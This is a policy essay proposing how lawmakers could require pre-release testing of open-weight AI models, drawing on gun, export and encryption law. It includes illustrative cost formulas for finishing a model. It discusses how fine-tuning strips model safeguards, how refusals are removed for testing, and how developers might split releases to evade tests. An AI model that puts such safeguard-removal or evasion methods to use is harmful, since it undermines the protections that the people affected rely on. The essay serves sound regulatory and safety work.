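The thresholds therefore identify large developers better than they identify dangerous modifications. The Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities and may change its approach. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers of open-weight models begin capability tests at a more cautious point than developers of closed models do, because they can't control a model after release. Legislators could likewise set a lower threshold for open-weight models, though it would cover many more developers of harmless models.

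California has an early chance to revise its count. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. Counting everyone's training would close the gap in the second example, but the original developer could not know in advance how much training a future buyer would add. The law would also need to specify which of the two companies has to test the result.

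## How a testing rule for unfinished models could be written

A test that counts operations misses the invented release because the buyer adds so few. Gun, chemical, export and encryption law use other tests. Applying each one to the same release shows which facts an AI rule would have to consider. No court or agency has applied any of these tests to a model. The comparison below, the draft rule after it and the dollar figures for the invented release are all illustrative.

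### The invented release under four older tests

Suppose a developer publishes model weights that pass a safety test, along with a dataset, a training script and a guide. A buyer uses them to finish the model in 40 hours on 64 rented processors, for $7,680. Suppose also that the law already controls the finished model, as it controls a working gun or an illegal drug.

The "readily" test in gun law would probably cover this release if regulators count the dataset, script and guide the way ATF counts jigs. Finishing the model is cheap and takes little skill. The time is harder to fit within the test, because 40 hours is five times as long as the longest job a court accepted in the earlier gun cases. But the buyer spends most of those hours waiting, so the answer may depend on whether a judge counts machine time. The developer could also argue that a general-purpose model is like the raw block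 of metal that ATF exempts.

A precursor list would not cover the release unless officials had named the dataset before the developer published it, which is unlikely for a new dataset. Listing it afterwards would not remove copies already made. The developer might still be guilty under a law that punishes suppliers who had reasonable cause to expect misuse, depending on what the developer knew.

Arms export law uses an identifiable-stage test, which ATF, in its 2022 rule, traces back to at least 1939 for unfinished gun frames. The test would not cover the weights, since nothing in them shows what they will become. It might cover the dataset, because an expert can recognise a collection of worked attacks on real software much as an inspector recognises a casting for a rifle receiver.

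The encryption rule on open interfaces would probably not cover the weights either, because the weights can be trained in any way. The script is more likely to be covered if the developer wrote it to load one particular dataset.

| Test | Weights with the kit | Weights alone | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Readily" | Probably applies | Depends on how hard the data is to get | Whether the kit and the machine time count |
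| Precursor list | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Whether officials listed the dataset before publication |
| Identifiable stage | May apply to the dataset | Doesn't apply | Whether a file shows what it is for |
| Open interface | May apply to the script | Doesn't apply | Whether the release has a mechanism for one particular missing part |

Only "readily" depends on how much work remains, so the draft rule starts from it.

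### The eight gun-law factors as measurements

ATF's eight factors have no units, but most of them have a natural measurement for a model. The table lists those measurements, with values for the invented release.

| Factor | Measurement for a model | Invented release with its kit |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours of human work, and separately hours of machine time | 10 and 40 |
| Ease | Number of technical choices the instructions leave open | Almost none |
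| Expertise | Experience of the least experienced tester who succeeds | Can rent processors and run a script |
| Equipment | Processors needed, and whether a buyer can rent them | 64, rented |
| Parts | Cost of finding or making the missing data | $0 |
| Expense | Total cost, including failed attempts | $10,600 |
| Scope | Extra computation as a share of the original training | About 0.004% |
| Feasibility | Share of attempts that reach the dangerous level without ruining the model | 80% |

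Renting equipment can cost a buyer far less than purchasing it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Release* that fully fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. That requires 41 Nvidia H100 processors, which would have cost just over $1 million at early 2025 prices. Renting 41 processors for 40 hours at $3 an hour each costs $4,920. Solaiman and colleagues also note that well-designed interfaces let people without a technical background do technical tasks, including fine-tuning. The expertise a buyer needs can therefore fall even if the training method stays the same.

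The data needed to finish a model is like a missing gun part. In the 1980 case that the government lost, *United States v. Seven Misc. Firearms*, a witness said that nobody in the country could buy the barrel for one of the rifles. But someone could import a working rifle of a similar type and use its barrel. Similarly, a buyer who can't find a dataset may be able to generate the data with a stronger model that already has the ability. Testers should therefore estimate the cost of the cheapest substitute for the missing data, not just the cost of the original.

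Feasibility matters because training runs fail. Casper and colleagues point out that even a standard fine-tuning attack depends on choices such as the learning rate, the number of steps and the training algorithm. If each run costs R and succeeds with probability p, a buyer needs 1/p runs on average, so the expected cost of completion is

D + W + R/p

where D is the cost of data and W is the cost of wages. Suppose the kit reduces the work to 10 hours at $100 an hour and gives each run an 80% chance of success. The total is then $0 + $1,000 + $9,600, or $10,600. Without the kit, the buyer might spend $40,000 on data and 300 hours on the work, and succeed in one run out of four. That comes to $40,000 + $30,000 + $30,720, or $100,720. The same weights cost more than nine times as much to complete.

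The formula treats each attempt as independent. In practice, people either learn from failures, which lowers the cost, or use a method that never works, so spending more doesn't help. Testers should therefore report the success rate and the team's skill next to the dollar figure. Scope is the least useful of the eight measurements, because a very small amount of extra training can make a large difference.

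### A draft rule

A rule based on these measurements might read as follows:

> Before a developer publishes the weights of a model above a set size, a qualified team must try to complete the model. The team may use public material and anything the developer or its partners supply or point to, and may spend up to a fixed budget. If the completed model reaches a listed level of dangerous ability, the developer may not publish the release in that form.

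Lawmakers could reasonably choose different wording for any part of this rule. None of the older laws helps to set the listed levels of ability, so lawmakers would have to get those from elsewhere.

### What the team tests

The team should get the kit as well as the weights. Under the narrowest option, it would get only the weights and have to find its own data. In the example, it would then report a cost of $100,720, although a buyer with the kit would pay only $10,600. Lawmakers could also copy the part of ATF's advisory that counts links to other vendors' tools, so that a developer couldn't avoid the rule by leaving the dataset on someone else's website and linking to it.

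Several researchers already want developers to test modified models. Casper and colleagues consider this testing necessary for assessing real-world risk, but in March 2026 they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's criteria, and most met none. Toh and Jain would restrict access to models whose safeguards don't survive adversarial fine-tuning.

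These proposals mainly concern what outsiders could do to the weights. The idea of also counting what the developer supplies comes from gun law, but Özcan and colleagues give a reason for it, warning that publishing data and code with the weights gives attackers more to work with.

The team should remove the model's refusals before adding anything. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* offers software for this step that measures a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, the difference grew with model size. Measuring at this point separates abilities that the published model already had, but that its refusals masked, from abilities that the kit adds.

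### A fixed reference completion

The Supreme Court could judge the Polymer80 kit quickly because it could compare the kit with a starter gun, which takes less than an hour to convert into a working firearm. An AI rule could create a similar standard by fixing the team, budget and time allowed for finishing a model. This reference completion would be the same for every developer, and developers could try it privately before submitting a model.

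The budget determines which releases fail:

- At $5,000, the invented release passes with or without its kit.
- At $50,000, it fails with the kit and passes without it.
- At $1 million, it fails either way.

A rule aimed at kits therefore needs a budget in the middle range. A very large budget would make kits irrelevant, because the team could afford to build its own. It would also stop many developers who weren't trying to evade anything.

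Lawmakers deciding what kind of team a test should simulate could start from the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which divides potential misusers into four groups. Ordinary users don't change the weights. Skilled developers use one machine and public fine-tuning tools. Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have money, computing power and private data comparable to those of the model's original developer. The framework recommends judging open weights by what this last group could extract. That is the cautious choice, but a legal test on that scale would be slow and expensive, and few capable models might pass. A professional team seems a better default for a law that applies to many releases.

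A weak testing team will report too high a cost for completing a model. One remedy is to have every team also complete a reference model, an older model kept by a regulator. Suppose a strong team needs $200,000 to complete the reference model and $50,000 to complete the new one, while a weak team needs $400,000 and $100,000. If models that cost less than $75,000 to complete fail the test, the new model fails when the strong team tests it but passes when the weak team does. Both teams find that the new model costs a quarter as much to complete as the reference model, so a limit expressed as a ratio gives the same result for both. This works only if the weak team is equally weak on both models. Lawmakers would also have to fix the reference model's cost in dollars at some date, because otherwise better methods would make both models cheaper to complete without changing the ratio.

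Developers should not choose their own testers. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI's test of gpt-oss for relying on internal frameworks and having no external oversight. This criticism is a little harsh, since METR reviewed the method, but METR did not get OpenAI's reasons for its thresholds. Toh and Jain recommend that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, certify which level of access suits a model. The same bodies could run the reference completion or license others to do it.

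### Work that a second company adds

A reference completion also helps settle who tests a model that one company starts and another finishes. If a model has passed a test with a $50,000 budget, the result covers most changes that cost less. A hospital that spends $5,000 adapting the model would not need its own test. A company that spends $42 million on further training, like the buyer in the earlier example who takes the total past 10^26 operations, would need to test its version before publishing it.

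Small changes can add up. If one company spends $40,000 modifying a tested model and another spends $40,000 modifying the result, the second company should have to test, because the total is above $50,000. It can know this only if the first company publishes what it spent. The original test also can't cover data that the testers had no way of getting, so anyone who trains the model on private data about a dangerous subject should have to test it, however little they spend.

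### Splitting a release among related parties

A developer could try to pass the test by publishing the weights itself and having someone else publish the dataset. The draft rule would count as a single release everything published by the developer, companies under common control with it, its paid contractors, and partners acting under an agreement with it. Gun law already works this way, and ATF's advisory cites a 1972 appeals court decision that courts must disregard a separate corporation if its owners use it to get around a statute.

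Deciding when the duty applies is harder. Suppose a developer publishes weights in March, its sister company publishes the dataset in June, and a stranger posts a better script in July. If nobody had planned the second release, it would be unfair to declare the first unlawful in June. The rule could instead require the sister company to have the weights tested with the dataset before publishing it. If the developer had planned both releases, it would have broken the rule in March by withholding the dataset from the test. The rule would not cover the stranger unless the developer had paid for the script or supplied unpublished material for it.

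Regulators will rarely find a written agreement between two parties, so a law could presume that they are related if one funded the other or gave it private data, and let them rebut the presumption with records made at the time. Export law already requires developers to use such records to show that they did not design a part specially for a weapon.

### Knowledge and purpose

So far, the test does not depend on why the developer published anything. One way for lawmakers to add purpose is to require it alongside ease. Part of the American definition of a destructive device, quoted by ATF, does this by covering parts that are "designed or intended" for converting something into such a device and that someone can readily assemble into one. An AI rule that required both would spare researchers who publish in good faith, but regulators would again need evidence of what the developer intended.

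Purpose could instead be a reason for a stricter test. For example, if a developer knows or has reasonable cause to believe that buyers will use a release to build a dangerous model, the budget could rise from $50,000 to $1 million. The invented weights without their kit would pass the ordinary test but fail the stricter one. A developer that advertised how quickly its model learns to break into networks would get the stricter test, while one that said nothing would still get the ordinary one. A harmless stated purpose should not lower the budget. Similarly, in Toh and Jain's scheme for access, a model's declared purpose can't reduce the restrictions that its abilities call for.

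If the rule considers a developer's purpose, a model card that warns about misuse could be used as evidence that the developer expected it, and lawyers would advise developers to write less. The law could prevent this by excluding safety warnings and test results from the evidence of purpose. It could also reserve criminal penalties for people who knowingly evade the test, which would help with the problem of fair warning.

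### Later releases and falling costs

The invented weights pass a $50,000 test without the kit because completing them costs $100,720. If that cost fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop below $50,000 after about eight months. To stay above a limit L for T years while costs fall by a factor f each year, a model has to start at

L × f^T

For two years of protection at that rate, the starting cost would have to be $450,000. If costs fell 60-fold a year, the highest estimate for AI training as a whole, it would have to be $180 million. The real requirement may be lower, because wages and data probably get cheaper more slowly than computing, but no plausible margin would last long at the faster rate.

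The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* ties retesting to changes the developer makes, and separately advises developers to review whether overall trends have changed the right threshold for release. A law could require that review on a regular schedule. Each year the testing body would repeat the reference completion on a sample of published models, using the best methods then available. It could not withdraw a model that had become cheap to complete, but it could use the new cost when assessing the developer's next version, any dataset or script the developer still wanted to publish, and larger models built the same way.

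The testing body would have to be careful with the results, because a public list of models that anyone can now complete for $20,000 would help people who want to misuse them. It might do better to inform developers, hosting sites and the companies whose software is at risk, and publish only the general trend.

### What happens to a release that fails

The rule could still allow a limited release of a model that fails the test. In the example, the developer could publish the weights but withhold the dataset and script, or release the model in stages. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers let credentialed researchers download models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends staged or restricted release for models of intermediate risk, and suspending release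 for those that cross a red line.

A developer could also publish most of a model and keep some of its layers on its own computers, so that users would need the developer's help each time they ran the model. Casper and colleagues discuss this as a temporary stage before full release. Nobody knows how much it would cost an attacker to reconstruct the missing layers of a large model. A regulator would have to treat the published part as an unfinished model and measure the cost of completing it.

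Sites that host models could enforce some of this. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes them as the natural place to check who is downloading a model, but adds that restrictions on the original often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. Hosting sites also have trouble finding and removing models that break their policies, according to Casper and colleagues. Sites could not feasibly check every upload, but a duty to ask for the test record of any large model, and to remove a dataset or model when the testing body asks, seems workable.

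One argument against restricting releases at all, made in *The Open Weight Paradox*, is that people who lose access to open models will turn to informal channels or foreign providers, where regulators can see less. The paper cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs, so many countries depend on models that others have trained. Toh and Jain report that the NTIA, an American government agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later. Open models have become much more capable since then. Although *The Open Weight Paradox* opposes restricting access, its suggested measures include retesting models after modification and liability for hosting platforms.

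### A general model has no single purpose

The Supreme Court could easily call a gun kit a weapon because the kit can only become a gun, whereas a base model has many possible uses and its developer may have had no particular one in mind.

The draft rule avoids this problem by measuring an ability, such as writing working attacks on software, rather than the model's intended purpose. A developer with peaceful intentions can therefore fail the test. This will happen more often over time, because better base models need less work to become dangerous. If the budget stays fixed, a point may come when hardly any leading base model passes. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether to accept more risk or give up open release of models at that level.

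### Base models and recipes are ordinary research

A rule that counts everything a developer supplies will make a company that releases only weights look safer than a university that also releases its datasets and training scripts. It will be hardest on the most transparent developers, who publish these materials so that others can check and extend their work.

Testers can reduce the unfairness by completing the model with and without each extra file. A dataset of radiological images would make no difference to a model's hacking ability, so the university could publish it freely. If only one file brings the cost below the limit, the university could give that file only to vetted researchers and publish the rest. Developers who filter dangerous text out of their training data would benefit, as long as they kept the removed text private. Scientists would still have to wait for a test, and some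 would have to apply for data they can now download. Datasets for finding software flaws would be the most contentious, because defenders need them as much as attackers do.

### Other people may supply the missing part

In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had altered specifically to remove their safeguards. Most of those people presumably had no connection to the original developers. A rule about what the developer supplies may seem pointless if strangers will finish the model anyway.

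The reference completion partly solves this problem, because the team takes the stranger's place. The team can use anything public and create whatever else it can afford, but it can't anticipate a stranger with an unusual dataset or a better idea. A rule could require that person to test the completed model before publishing it, but an anonymous uploader would ignore the rule. The 7,000 models are also weaker evidence than they seem, since removing refusals is much easier than adding an ability.

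### A release cannot be recalled

The draft rule cannot undo the release of a model that passes today and becomes dangerous next year. A margin above the limit only delays the problem. Staged release gives outside testers time to look for a cheap way to finish the model before the weights are public, but they may not find it until afterward.

The rule is therefore more useful against developers who supply a kit for completing a model than against progress in general. It makes these developers test the kit while withholding it can still help. If a stranger would need two years to complete the model without the kit, withholding it gives companies two years to repair their software, which helps only if they use the time.

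### Foreign developers

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that most of the largest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, while Western ones are mostly smaller. An American or European rule could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. Safeguards would not make up for the missing test. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI.

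A country can still regulate the hosting sites, cloud providers and businesses within its borders. It could forbid them to offer or sell an untested model. This would matter to a foreign developer that wants paying customers there, but determined users would download the model elsewhere. *The Open Weight Paradox* makes a similar point about evasion, citing a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of controlled Nvidia chips, and weights are far easier to move than chips.

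If other countries did not follow, a domestic rule would mostly hold back domestic developers, and it would do little good wherever an equally dangerous foreign model was already available. Lawmakers could exempt releases that add nothing to what people can already download, but they would also need an absolute limit, because small increases in danger add up. Voluntary adoption may achieve more than a domestic rule. Z.ai helped write a framework that calls for worst-case fine-tuning before release, so at least one major Chinese developer accepts the idea on paper.

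### Small developers

Training the invented model from scratch would cost its developer about $190 million at the prices used here, so a $50,000 test is a negligible addition. For a university group that trains a small model for $20,000, the same test would cost more than the research.

The size threshold would exempt most such groups. But a threshold based only on training computation would miss small models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, so the testing body could also run a short, inexpensive screening test and require the full test only when the result looks worrying. Even the screening test would have to include some fine-tuning. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) supports looking for less burdensome tests that are equally effective, but says researchers first have to identify them by recording what each test costs and how much it reveals.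 Until they do, a government that wants small developers to take the full test could pay for it.
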